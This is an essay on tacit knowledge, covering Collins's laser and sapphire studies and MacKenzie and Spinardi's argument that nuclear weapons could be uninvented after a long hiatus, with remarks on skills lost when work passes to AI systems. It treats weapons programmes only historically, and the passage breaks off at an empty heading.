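# Tacit knowledge, the uninvention of weapons, and whether lost skills can be recovered

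## What tacit knowledge is and why its loss matters

If people stop doing a complex job for a generation, whether others can start again from the documents left behind depends on how much of the job its practitioners wrote down, and on how much anyone could have written down. Philosophers and sociologists call the unwritten part tacit knowledge, and have studied it since the middle of the twentieth century. In 1995 two sociologists used the idea to argue that the world could in part uninvent even nuclear weapons, which most people regard as a permanent discovery. Organisations that hand work to AI systems now face a similar question, since their staff stop practising work that they may one day want back.

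### Explicit and tacit knowledge

The two sociologists, Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, wrote an article that is reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*. They define explicit knowledge as information or instructions that people can put into words or symbols, and can therefore store, copy and hand on by impersonal means such as a document or computer file. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that nobody has put completely into that form, and perhaps nobody can, so people cannot pass it on through documents and files alone. MacKenzie and Spinardi give the example of riding a bicycle. Most people can do it but hardly anyone can say how, and parents teach children by showing them and letting them try.

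The definition covers both knowledge that nobody has written down yet and knowledge that nobody can write down. Someone with enough patience may still write down the first kind, a process researchers call codification. No archive can ever fully capture the second kind. Much of the later dispute is about which kind people are dealing with when they call a skill tacit.

The term comes from Michael Polanyi, who qualified as a physician and became a leading physical chemist before turning to philosophy late (Ray, *Rethinking Tacit Knowledge*). His best-known statement of the idea, in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), is that "we can know more than we can tell". He had already argued in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that a cyclist stays upright by coordinating many small muscular acts, and is aware of them only through their result. Attending to the parts spoils the performance, so a player who watches the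 bat instead of the ball misses the stroke. Polanyi thought that intellectual skills work in the same way. A medical student can read the symptoms of a disease in a textbook, but learns to recognise the disease at the bedside, with a teacher.

In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi argued that an art nobody can write a prescription for passes only from master to apprentice, and that one that has "fallen into disuse for the period of a generation is altogether lost" (quoted in the London School of Economics guide *Tacit Knowledge*). MacKenzie and Spinardi are more careful. They point to archaeologists who believe they have recovered the Stone Age craft of flint knapping, long extinct in industrial societies. The archaeologists lacked sufficient instructions and had to create the skill again, so nobody can be sure that they knap as their ancestors did.

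In *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1946), delivered as a lecture in 1945, the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle imagines a clever chess player who gives a weak opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them but still plays badly, because he does not see which maxim fits the position, or sees it and cannot apply it. A further maxim about when to use the others would not help, because he would need skill to apply that one too, and so on without end. Knowing how to do something therefore cannot consist in knowing a list of truths about it.

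Ryle did not think this made skill mysterious. He accepted that it is always possible in principle to explain why a skilled person tends to succeed. His objection applies even when the explanation is perfect, so it also applies to a perfect archive, which still needs someone competent enough to use it.

### Building a laser from papers

The classic field study of tacit knowledge is *The TEA Set* (Collins 1974), in which the British sociologist Harry Collins traced how other laboratories learned to build a laser developed in Canada. In the late 1960s many physicists were trying to get more power out of gas lasers by raising the gas pressure, but were failing because the electric discharge that feeds the laser tends to collapse into an arc. A Canadian defence laboratory solved the problem in 1968, kept its success secret for two years, and announced the transversely excited atmospheric pressure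 laser, or TEA laser, early in 1970. Collins gave the laboratories invented names and called the Canadian one Origin.

In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. One was a government defence laboratory, which he called Grimbledon, another was a separate, probably civil, government establishment, and the other five were university physics departments. He had asked each group to name the others, then checked the list against a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, grant applications and the literature, and found nobody he had missed. He interviewed members of all seven, and later went to the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain. Building the laser was a small job. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anybody who had built the simpler version before could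 build another in a few days. Success was easy to recognise, because a working TEA laser could make the laboratory wall smoke, as Collins recalled in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021).

Scientists trying to build the laser had plenty of written information. Most of the British scientists learned that the laser existed from a note in *New Scientist* in January 1970. A first journal article followed in June, and papers citing it appeared at a steady rate of about thirteen a quarter, alongside preprints and internal reports. Several groups tried to build a laser from written material alone, but nobody Collins spoke to had succeeded. Apart from Origin, every laboratory in the study that got a laser working had learned from a group that already had one, through visits, telephone calls or staff moving between laboratories. Of the twelve links between laboratories that he mapped, four involved somebody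 moving for a longer period. The teachers had all built a working laser themselves. Collins heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built one.

Ordinary secrecy was part of the reason. Scientists wrote the early articles to claim priority, and a member of Origin told Collins that a published paper always proves you have done the thing but never enables anyone else to do it. Visitors got answers to their questions but little more, and one scientist said he told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth".

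But openness would not have been enough, because the teachers did not fully understand their own laser. One developer had four conflicting theories of how it worked. A source laboratory gave out equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One group found the electrodes impossible to make, and lost perhaps six months and £2,000. Meanwhile, another British group had filed the shapes roughly from templates, an American group had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

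A detail that looked trivial could determine whether a laser worked. Collins explained in the Physics Today interview that a builder working from a circuit diagram naturally stood the heavy capacitor on the bench. The lead to the top electrode was then too long, so its inductance (its opposition to a rapid change in current) was too high and the laser did not work. People who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor up near the electrode.

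In 2021 Collins said that nobody built a working laser without spending time in a laboratory that already had one. His claim in the original 1974 paper was weaker. He counted telephone calls among the useful contacts and granted that a group might reinvent the device without reading anything. Grimbledon and a French laboratory had come within six months of Origin on the more advanced version. Even after a visit, attempts often failed and led to more visits. Collins himself said that the field suited his thesis unusually well because it was new, so few builders had picked up the relevant habits in their training.

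### How researchers detect it

Nobody can observe tacit knowledge directly, so researchers infer it, for example by asking practitioners how they do something and treating their inability to answer as a sign of it. Polanyi had laboratory support for this inference. Psychologists showed people a series of nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon began to anticipate the shocks at the right moments, but they named the wrong syllables when asked which ones came before a shock.

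The same experiment exposes a weakness in the inference, because the experimenters knew which syllables brought the shock. An observer may be able to record what a performer cannot say. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made this objection in 1968. As LSE summarises it, a person can know how to do something without being able to say how it is done, but there must be an answer. Polanyi partly agreed. He wrote that motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill and that trainers may find the results useful, but that the learner still has to discover the knack of combining them. Expert testimony is also open to bias, because experts whose standing depends on being hard to replace have a reason to describe their work as an art.

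The other way is to watch people try to copy something from documents, and to infer tacit knowledge if they fail and then succeed after personal contact. This method does not rely on what experts say about themselves, but a copy can fail for many reasons. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) lists five sorts of knowledge that a laboratory visit can pass on. The first is concealed knowledge, which includes tricks of the trade that a group keeps to itself and details that a journal had no room to print.

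His case there shows how easily an observer can blame missing skill for a failure caused by a poor specimen. Physicists at Moscow State University had reported for about twenty years that sapphire crystals ring for an extremely long time when struck. They measured this by the quality factor, or Q, and had reached 400 million, while nobody in the West had got beyond about 50 million. In 1998 members of a Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and a Moscow scientist then spent a week in Glasgow, but neither visit produced a high reading. He left a crystal behind, which the Glasgow group hung in twenty different ways over three weeks without getting above about 20 million. When they wrote to him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that this crystal was not as good as he had told them. In June 1999, after another visit with another crystal and a week of long days, the group measured more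 than 100 million. Skill had passed between the laboratories, and a member of the Glasgow group later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

Collins has since reclassified some of his own evidence. He wrote in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* that much of what the laser builders lacked was tacit "for no deep reason". People kept secrets, or did not realise what the learner needed to hear. He now distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge and calls this kind relational. He thinks people can make it explicit a bit at a time. A failed copy therefore shows that the documents were incomplete, but not that complete ones would have been impossible to write.

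A failed copy also doesn't show that the missing knowledge is hard to acquire. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, describes engineers in Iran's uranium enrichment programme who had the materials and plenty of information but still lost a significant number of machines because of a small mistake in how they assembled them. They found the problem themselves by trial and error, which probably took some weeks. A successful copy can make a task seem to need less tacit knowledge than it does, since the copiers may bring the skill from a related trade. Collins noticed that laboratories with more relevant experience needed fewer visits.

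### Nuclear weapons, and work handed to AI

Two laboratories design the nuclear explosives in American weapons. Los Alamos, in New Mexico, made the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, and the government founded Livermore, in California, as a second centre in 1952. For decades their designers could check a design, and their own judgement, by exploding a device. The United States ended explosive testing in 1992 and, at about the same time, stopped developing and producing new warheads. Since then a programme called stockpile stewardship has maintained the weapons through computer simulation, experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, and regular inspection of weapons from the stockpile. The laboratories kept their records, the weapons and many of the people, so the break in American weapons work was only partial, and researchers have been able to observe it from the inside.

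MacKenzie and Spinardi considered a longer and more complete break. If nobody designed or produced nuclear weapons for long enough, perhaps two generations, the tacit knowledge behind them might vanish with the people who held it. Others could still make the weapons, but only by reinventing them, because the surviving diagrams, instructions and objects would not be enough to copy from.

The claim applies to any job that has a large unwritten part and that people stop doing for long enough. This happens in an organisation when AI systems take over a task, such as deciding benefit claims, and staff at most supervise. The rules, manuals and old case files survive, but the staff no longer practise the work. Everyone concerned knows when weapons production stops, but this lapse is easy to miss because the decisions keep being made.

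In 1995 MacKenzie and Spinardi could still describe tacit knowledge as a major barrier to putting human know-how into intelligent machines. Systems that learn from examples have since overcome much of that barrier without anyone first writing the rules down. LSE is right that a machine's success at a task would not show that people could perform the task without tacit knowledge. So an office can hand a job over to a machine without anyone recording its tacit part, and staff who wanted to take the job back a generation later might have no practitioner to learn from and no full description to read.

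## Three kinds of tacit knowledge and whether they can be written down

Staff trying to revive a lapsed job need to know how much of the missing knowledge their predecessors could have written down. *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (Collins 2010), published decades after Collins's laser study, addresses this question and sorts tacit knowledge by what stops people from making it explicit. Relational tacit knowledge stays unwritten because of how people deal with one another, and somatic tacit knowledge because of how human bodies and brains work. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to the shared practice of a society, and Collins thinks nobody can foresee how to write it down.

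Most jobs need all three kinds at once. They feel the same to a learner, because learning each one requires spending time with somebody who already has it. Collins believes this is why researchers, himself included, failed to distinguish them for so long.

### Knowledge that nobody got round to writing

Relational tacit knowledge includes trade secrets. Collins cites a study of Japanese folk potters, whose apprentices are not supposed to ask questions and who describe learning as stealing the master's secrets. It also includes knowledge that isn't passed on even though everyone is willing to talk. An expert may leave out a detail because he assumes the learner already knows it, which Collins calls mismatched salience. Or neither of them may know that the detail matters, which he calls unrecognised knowledge. One builder of a TEA laser knew that the top leads had to be short, but the length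 he considered short was too long, and the laser failed. Physicists later specified a length of eight inches or less, which anybody could then pass on in a letter.

Collins concludes that people can make any single piece of relational knowledge explicit, but never all of it at once, because someone will always be keeping secrets and no expert can identify everything a stranger doesn't know.

The economists Robin Cowan, Paul David and Dominique Foray had already taken this idea further in 2000, arguing that people leave much knowledge unwritten only because writing it down would cost more than it is worth. On that view, a skill that looks inexpressible may be one that nobody has paid to record. Collins's example of an old warehouseman fits this view. The man cannot list the location of every part in the store, but if a colleague describes a part or shows him a broken one, he walks straight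 to the right shelf. The firm could replace him with numbered racks and a good catalogue, but if he is reliable, keeping him may be cheaper. Collins counts knowledge left tacit for this reason as relational, because the firm could have chosen to write it down.

But a firm decides whether a catalogue is worth making while the warehouseman is still there. After he retires, somebody would have to open every box to make one. So an organisation that expects a hiatus has reason to write down much that it could sensibly leave unwritten if the work were going to continue. Otherwise the knowledge is lost when the people leave, though later workers can sometimes rediscover it by experiment, as the engineers in Iran's enrichment programme did when they traced their assembly mistake.

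Collins disagrees that enough effort would capture all tacit knowledge. He criticizes Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi, two management scholars who described the development of a home bread-making machine. Its designers learned how a baker kneaded, described it as a "twist and stretch", and designed the machine to do the same. Collins accepts that this knowledge was merely unspoken. But a baker also judges what sort of loaf suits which customer, and how much care it deserves. The machine offers a few settings, and the household supplies the remaining judgment by buying the right flour and choosing the right button. To illustrate this, Collins asks the reader to imagine delivering the machine to people in the Amazon who have never seen yeast or an electric socket.

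### Balancing a bicycle and riding it in traffic

Polanyi's cyclist became the standard example of tacit knowledge, but Collins thinks it combines two separate abilities. One is keeping the bicycle upright, and Polanyi wrote down the rule for it. If the bicycle leans by an angle α at speed v, the rider must steer towards the lean along a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α. Doubling the speed quadruples the required radius, and doubling the lean halves it.

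No cyclist can use the formula for balancing, because the bicycle would fall over before they worked out the answer. Collins imagines riding on a small asteroid with almost no gravity, where a rider who began to tip would have time to look up the correction in a booklet and apply it, as if assembling flat-pack furniture. A machine with fast enough feedback could use the formula on Earth. The knowledge stays tacit because human reactions are too slow, so Collins calls it somatic. Typing is another of his examples. Skilled touch typists usually cannot write out the keyboard layout, though they can find every key by touch.

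In principle, then, science can explain a somatic skill and engineers can build a machine that does the same task, but neither gives the skill to a person. Thornton (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, argues that Collins has described the task and lost sight of the knowledge. Thornton says it would be odd if a robot cyclist somewhere else made a human cyclist's knowledge less tacit. The objection seems right when the aim is to recover a skill, because people who had stopped cycling could have both the scientific explanation and the robot and still be unable to ride. It is also compatible with Collins's own scheme, which distinguishes four senses of making something explicit and separates a scientific explanation or a working machine from instructions that a person can follow.

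Somatic skill lasts fairly well in the people who have it. Collins thinks that learning to balance changes the brain, nerves and muscles fairly permanently, and that any later loss resembles a weightlifter's muscles wasting. The skill is lost when those people die, but newcomers may be able to relearn it if the equipment survives, because a learner who falls off knows at once that something went wrong. A supporting example comes from the philosopher Stephen Turner, who points out in *Tacitness in Practice Theory* (2013) that American Indians became skilled riders after horses reached them, while perhaps owing little or nothing to European traditions of horsemanship.

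The other ability is riding in traffic, which Collins treats as collective. A cyclist has to know how to catch a driver's eye at a busy junction without inviting the wrong response, and how to do this differs between Amsterdam, Delhi and Beijing. When Collins visited China in 2005, his driver saved a few hundred metres by crossing an elevated highway and leaving it down the on-ramp, while the vehicles coming up split to pass on either side. The Chinese passengers found this unremarkable. Collins can describe the principle that drivers share responsibility for avoiding one another, but he does not think the description would enable anyone to drive there, because Italian drivers share responsibility too, and Chinese habits would not work in Italy.

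He tests whether a long enough set of instructions would help by imagining a book that lists every question of up to 100 characters with an answer of the same length. A typewriter offers about 100 different characters, so there are 100²⁰⁰, or 10⁴⁰⁰, possible question-and-answer strings, far more than there are particles in the universe. Even if somebody picked out all the sensible ones, the book would capture the language at only one moment. A version compiled in the 1940s would sound wrong today, and if someone kept it up to date, the social knowledge would be in that person, not in the book. An office manual likewise records how people applied the rules when they wrote it, so a reader a generation later has to guess which parts still fit.

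Collins also thought that nobody could foresee a machine acquiring this kind of knowledge. Language models have since gone a long way towards acquiring it, but this has not produced a set of rules that people can read.

A person cut off from the group loses collective knowledge gradually. Collins remarks that someone shut in a room in the morning will still speak fluently in the evening, but over a longer time their usage will drift from everyone else's. Someone who comes back can catch up by joining in again, but only if the group has kept up the practice. If people took up cycling again in a city where nobody had cycled for fifty years, they could work out new conventions that might serve them well, but they could not check them against the old ones.

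### Whether a group can hold knowledge

Collins says that collective knowledge is located in the collectivity, and that individuals feed on it like parasites. Turner denies that any such collective holder exists. The usual argument for one is that people could not communicate without a shared framework, so they must have one. Turner accepts that communication needs something beyond explicit rules, but says it doesn't follow that everyone has the same thing in their heads. For that, people would have to copy each other's tacit knowledge without error, and even explicit communication is full of errors. Training works by correction, which can guarantee only that people perform alike. Their inner habits may differ a great deal, just as the same prayer affects different people differently. *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* (2013) applies this argument to Collins, saying that his evidence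 shows people interacting, which is a social fact, and that he treats it as proof of a collective fact.

Collins gives a partial answer in the book, where he writes that readers who dislike the idea of a collective mind can think of all the brains linked by speech as one big neural network, with the knowledge spread across the connections. Replying to a different critic, Charles Lowney, he compared the social to Newton's gravity, which nobody could see or touch but which had plain consequences. He said that he uses the social to explain other things and does not try to explain it, though he allowed that some genius might explain it tomorrow.

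This does not really answer Turner's point, because Turner accepts the consequences and offers a different cause for them. His account also has the advantage of needing no unexplained means of transmission. The dispute makes only a limited difference to recovering a lost skill, though, because both men think that newcomers learn by interacting with people who already have the skill, and neither thinks that a document could replace those people. Turner's view is the more hopeful one, because if training only ever produced similar performance, a new generation that performs as well as the old one has lost nothing that the old one shared.

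Turner's paper appeared in an issue of *Philosophia Scientiæ* devoted to Collins's book, with Léna Soler and Sjoerd Zwart among the guest editors. Soler and Zwart found the name and definition of the relational category unsatisfactory, and saw a serious asymmetry between it and the other two. Collins himself acknowledges this asymmetry, since only relational knowledge becomes explicit when social arrangements change. Soler and Zwart also asked that anyone who calls knowledge tacit or explicit say for whom and when. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, similarly thinks that secrets show how unclear the line between tacit and explicit can be, since a secret recipe is explicit to the people who keep it.

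Collins had already conceded in the book that, in strict logic, some relational knowledge might count as explicit. He still calls it tacit because learners experience it that way and have to get it through personal contact. But the request to say "for whom" is useful to anyone keeping an archive. "Keep the leads short" was a complete instruction for people who had seen a working laser. Fifty years later, the same words might not be enough for anyone.

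### Hanging a sapphire crystal

In Collins's study of sapphire, people put part of a skill into words. As the previous section described, the Glasgow group matched the long-ringing crystals of Moscow State University only after repeated visits. In the experiment, the physicists hang a small cylinder of sapphire by a single loop of thread or wire around its middle, clamp the ends above it, and pump the air out of the chamber. They set the crystal vibrating with an electric field, switch the field off, and use a laser to time how quickly the vibration dies away. A reliable reading takes about twenty minutes for a good crystal. Any energy that leaks into the thread, the clamp or the remaining air makes the crystal look worse than it is, so the skill lies in reducing these leaks.

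The visiting Russian, whom Collins calls Chekhov, taught the Glasgow group some details that a paper could have included. The group had been pumping out the chamber for about two and a half hours before each run, but Chekhov took half as long because a poorer vacuum was good enough for exploratory runs. The group had used long suspensions, while he used very short ones, which are less likely to vibrate in step with the crystal. A published diagram showed a crystal on a very short suspension, but readers could easily have taken it for a schematic drawing. Chekhov also supplied fine Chinese silk thread, where the group had been using steel piano wire.

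As far as Collins could tell, nobody had hidden these details on purpose. The vacuum on a trial run looks too trivial to report in a journal article. The two groups learned which details mattered only when they worked side by side, and then they could name them. Collins suggested that adding a little more information to experimental reports would help other scientists reproduce results. In the 2010 book he reclassified four of the five sorts of knowledge in the sapphire paper as relational, and said that the other could be either somatic or collective.

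Some of the skill stayed unwritten. Tungsten wire could give readings perhaps twice as high as silk, but only if someone polished it to exactly the right degree, which nobody could describe. The leader of the Glasgow group said the main thing they learned was patience. When several runs gave the same value, they would have accepted it, whereas Chekhov went on for days, making tiny changes. A manual can recommend patience, but how long to go on before believing a result is a matter of judgement, which the group learned by sitting beside him.

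The group also kept trying through months of failure because a few days of watching the Russians work had convinced its members that the Moscow result was real. A physicist told Collins something similar about another laser, which takes great patience to start: "Once you know it will go you can do it." A record that something once worked is therefore useful even if it explains nothing else, as long as the people who find it believe it.

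### What better records would have saved

For a technology or an office that has stopped, the useful division is between knowledge that better records would have saved and knowledge that only continued practice would have saved. This division does not match Collins's three kinds exactly. The warehouse catalogue and the silk thread belong in the first group, along with anything a practitioner could have explained if asked. Catching a driver's eye, judging when to stop adjusting the crystal, and balancing a bicycle belong in the second, although people can relearn to balance a bicycle by trial and error.

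Unrecognised knowledge is relational, but only practice preserves it until someone notices it. Nobody can write down a detail that nobody has noticed, but an apprentice may copy it without thinking. Writing in 1999, Collins mentions the varnish that Stradivari passed on to his apprentices. People had only just recognised its importance. If the workshop had closed for a generation, even excellent notes might well have left out what mattered about the varnish.

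Practitioners are also poor judges of which of their skills a document would preserve, because they have forgotten what it was like not to have them. A better test is to give the records to a competent outsider and see where the work goes wrong. The test has to happen while someone who can do the job is still available to explain the mistakes.

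## The argument that nuclear weapons could be uninvented

In 1983 the Harvard Nuclear Study Group, a panel of American defence and international relations scholars, compared the discovery of nuclear weapons to the discovery of fire. The group wrote that even if governments destroyed every arsenal, people would still know how to reinvent the weapons. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) accepted that published physics would survive anything short of a social catastrophe, but they questioned the assumption that everything else weapons makers need to know would also survive intact.

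The fullest text is the version in MacKenzie's book, *Tacit Knowledge and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. Its argument has four premises:

1. Designing and producing nuclear weapons takes knowledge that nobody has fully written down.
2. People get this knowledge by working alongside those who have it, or else by long trial and error.
3. Skills decay when people stop practising them, and disappear if the practitioners die without training successors.
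4. Nobody can recover a lost skill by copying, because no sufficient set of instructions exists. Recovering it need not be any easier than acquiring it was the first time, and the result may differ from the original.

Together these premises imply that nuclear weapons would have to be reinvented after a long enough hiatus. MacKenzie and Spinardi gave two generations only as an example, roughly the time in which the last experienced designers, and then the people they trained, would die. They said the weapons would then have been uninvented in an "important (though qualified) sense", and they left aside whether such a hiatus was desirable or likely.

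The argument would hold even if all the knowledge missing from the documents were what Collins calls relational, meaning that somebody could have recorded it but did not. It would fail if the unwritten part were small, or if a competent newcomer could rediscover it quickly. So the evidence has to show how much work remains for people who already have the documents.

### What the first designers had to learn

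MacKenzie and Spinardi began with wartime Los Alamos, where they could compare what scientists knew at the start with what they still had to do. The basic idea of the bomb was essentially complete by April 1943, when the theoretical physicist Robert Serber gave the first recruits five introductory lectures. The physicists trusted their theory. When a Harvard chemist argued that a nuclear weapon would be only a tenth as effective as a chemical one, they calculated that it would be at least a thousand times as powerful.

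They were much less accurate about the remaining work. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory because he thought putting a bomb together would be easy once somebody had produced the nuclear material. In May 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who became the laboratory's director, thought that three experienced theorists and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. That autumn the first plan for the laboratory provided for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000.

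Some of this growth came from a decision to purify plutonium at Los Alamos instead of at the reactors that made it. But much of it came from practical tasks the physicists had expected to be simple. They had assumed they could buy one major component from the armed forces, but had to design and test most of it themselves. The laboratory hired an entomologist and other biologists because they knew how to handle tiny samples. When the physicists' work on one problem became too mathematical, Geoffrey Taylor, a British specialist in fluid motion, supplied much of the intuitive understanding they lacked.

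MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledged that the physicists may have lacked only explicit knowledge that metallurgists and engineers already had. They thought the historical record counted against this, but only tentatively, because historians had not investigated the question. One of the worst setbacks at Los Alamos also had nothing to do with skill. In 1944 the laboratory found that plutonium from reactors behaved differently from the tiny samples it had studied, and had to abandon one of its designs. Once somebody had measured the difference, anybody could read about it. Los Alamos therefore shows that physics alone was nowhere near enough, but not how much of what the staff learned stayed unwritten.

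### What designers said about their work

MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of the weapons laboratories between 1989 and 1991. Neither researcher had security clearance, and they discussed only unclassified matters. By then American designers relied on computer programs, called codes, to simulate an explosion. A modern code had between 100,000 and a million lines, so if explicit knowledge could replace judgement anywhere, it should have done so here.

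The designers denied that computer codes had replaced their judgement. They said that even the best codes left out important physics, and that they had to adjust the codes against the results of real explosions. A prediction within 25 per cent of an explosion's measured power counted as pretty good. An experienced designer knew which parts of a code to trust, which approximations were safe, and how changes in age, temperature or manufacture would affect a weapon. One designer had tried to put this knowledge into a classified textbook but failed because it was "too dynamic".

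According to the interviewees, a new recruit with a relevant physics background took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully trained. One estimated that the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, down from a peak of about eighty around 1976. Another put the total at about seventy, forty at Livermore and thirty at Los Alamos. Younger designers learned by working with senior ones on designs and test results, and senior staff reviewed every proposal. One designer told the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson that perhaps one idea in twenty reached the test schedule, and that he had seen men in tears over the reaction to their ideas.

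Production involved judgement too. Weapons contain thousands of parts, and some get scratched during manufacture. The plants could not practically discard or fully test every scratched part, so they sent reports to the laboratories, where designers decided whether the damage mattered. In the late 1980s Livermore's designers handled 150 to 200 of these requests a month for each weapon system. For one manufacturing step, engineers tried several instruments and found none that could judge a surface as well as the human eye. A 1987 Livermore report to Congress said that documentation had "never been sufficiently exact to ensure replication", and that workers in the plants learned to bridge the gaps.

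These witnesses had an obvious motive to emphasise judgement, because many wanted to prevent a ban on nuclear testing, and the Livermore report was part of that campaign. MacKenzie and Spinardi admitted this, but replied that the few laboratory members who supported a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge either. Nor did the computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend the adequacy of their codes. This is a good reply to the suspicion that designers invented the role of judgement, but it is weaker evidence of how much judgement the work requires. Someone can support a ban, agree that judgement matters, and still think that a newcomer could acquire enough of it in a year or two.

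The sample also leaned towards senior people, because each contact led to others and only confident staff would discuss their work with outsiders. Nearly all had spent their careers on advanced weapons, which were designed so close to the limits of what would work that small changes could make them fail. One designer described much of the physics of nuclear weapons as "quite forgiving", and MacKenzie and Spinardi accepted that the role of judgement in simpler weapons was more open to dispute. A country returning to weapons work after two generations would probably start with a simple weapon, so the interviews provide little evidence about the case that matters most here.

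### Countries that started later

Later programmes give evidence about simpler weapons. If diagrams and published physics were enough to build a bomb, countries that started later should have been much faster, particularly if they had a detailed description of an existing bomb. The table uses MacKenzie and Spinardi's approximate dates and omits Israel and Pakistan, whose dates are uncertain.

| Programme | Start | First atomic test or weapon | Years | First hydrogen bomb test |
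| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | 1952 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | 1953 |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | 1957 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | 1968 |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | 1967 |
| India | about 1964 | 1974 | about 10 | none by 1995 |
| South Africa | 1971 | 1979 | 8 | none |

The Soviet Union began by trying to copy an American bomb from documents alone. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist who worked at Los Alamos with the British mission, had given Soviet intelligence a detailed description. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, already had a design in progress but thought a copy would be safer. Officials questioned why he needed the 70 people he requested for the first design centre. He eventually needed many times that number, and later said that his scientists had to repeat all the American calculations and experiments.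 Their main difficulties were in engineering, and in 1948 an experienced mechanical engineer joined as Khariton's deputy to run that side of the work.

Britain had documents and also more than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos. After American law ended the collaboration in 1946, they wrote a working manual from memory, hoping it would spare them "all the laborious Los Alamos work". They could list the bomb's components and explain its principle, but they were often unsure how to make the parts. In 1944 planners had expected an atomic research establishment of fewer than 400 people, including those working on reactors. By the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them on weapons alone. The team also gave up on an exact copy. Its leader, William Penney, reluctantly changed the design in 1950 over safety concerns, and the team changed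 it again in 1951.

France and China do not appear to have copied an earlier bomb. China's programme involved several hundred thousand people, including tens of thousands of peasants who learned to prospect for and refine uranium. The Soviet Union promised China a prototype bomb but never delivered one, and Chinese colleagues remembered the Soviet weapons designers sent to help them as "mute monks who would read but not speak".

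The dates do not measure skill directly. Every programme except Livermore had to produce its own nuclear material, which usually cost far more than designing the weapon, and nobody knows how long the design alone would have taken. The dates also depended on urgency and money. British ministries, for example, were slow to release skilled staff. MacKenzie and Spinardi accepted that these factors rule out any conclusion about how many months or years a design takes.

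Pakistan might have offered a better test. American officials said that China had given it the detailed design of a bomb that China had already exploded, and that Pakistan still needed several years to master part of it. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (Dennis, 2013) cites press reports that China also supplied enough uranium for two bombs. If so, the delay cannot be explained only by the time needed to produce material. But these are only press reports, and someone who spoke privately to MacKenzie and Spinardi doubted their account of the programme.

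The case of Livermore avoids the problem, because the laboratory could draw on the American stock of material and all the documents at Los Alamos. When it opened in September 1952, few of its staff had designed a weapon before. Its first two tests, in the spring of 1953, failed, and the first left the test tower standing. A hydrogen bomb test in 1954 produced less than a tenth of the expected energy. Livermore's first success came in March 1955, two and a half years after its founding. But the laboratory had deliberately chosen unfamiliar designs, so its failures are weaker evidence of how hard it would have been to copy an old one. It was also on bad terms with Los Alamos, which limited how much its staff could learn from the experienced designers there.

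Every foreign programme, however, seems to have succeeded at its first test. MacKenzie and Spinardi conceded that this counts against a strong version of their view. These programmes found their mistakes in workshops and laboratories before the test, so the missing knowledge meant they needed more time and staff but did not stop them.

Hydrogen bombs are a further difficulty for the argument, because three of the four countries that followed the United States went from an atomic to a hydrogen bomb in less than the seven years the Americans took. MacKenzie and Spinardi accepted that tacit knowledge probably matters less at this stage. They also pointed out that political opposition and doubts about whether the weapon was possible had delayed the Americans, while later countries knew that it could be done. These countries also had laboratories full of people who had just built atomic bombs.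 A country that had lost its skills would have no such staff and would need to rebuild an atomic bomb before attempting a hydrogen bomb.

### Buying the equipment

A modern programme can buy computers and precision machines that early designers had to build or do without. Sociologists call such a device a black box, because its users need not know how it works. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, which copies DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" to run it, but now laboratories buy a machine. If the same has happened with weapons work, equipment suppliers may have preserved some of the skill that the weapons makers lose.

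MacKenzie and Spinardi used Iraq as a test of this. Its programme began in the mid-1970s, had high priority and ample money, and drew on a relatively large number of trained scientists and engineers. Iraq searched the open literature thoroughly and bought much of the specialised equipment it needed from Western firms. After the 1991 Gulf War, international inspectors examined the programme in far more detail than outsiders usually can. They found that Iraq had produced at least five designs, each better than the one before, but had not settled on a practical weapon. MacKenzie and Spinardi quote an assessment that called the lack of skilled personnel the programme's "Achilles heel".

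Iraq had other problems besides a shortage of skill. In 1981 Israel bombed a reactor that may have been its intended source of plutonium, which left Iraq with the harder task of separating uranium. Foreign authorities intercepted some of its purchases. Its designers were also probably trying to fit the weapon to a missile, which was harder than building the bombs of 1945. Experts disagreed about how close Iraq had come. Its experience is good evidence that purchases do not remove the need for skill, but a poor guide to how long a better-placed buyer would take.

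Dennis calls a country's lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower", which makes a weapons programme fail more often at the start, cost more and take longer, but does not stop it. He thinks this delay is useful to governments trying to prevent the spread of weapons. In his view, intelligence agencies misjudged Iraq because they did not understand how skilled its staff were. They expected Iraq to start from where other countries had got to, but it was using an American method from the 1940s to separate uranium.

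### The Nth Country Experiment

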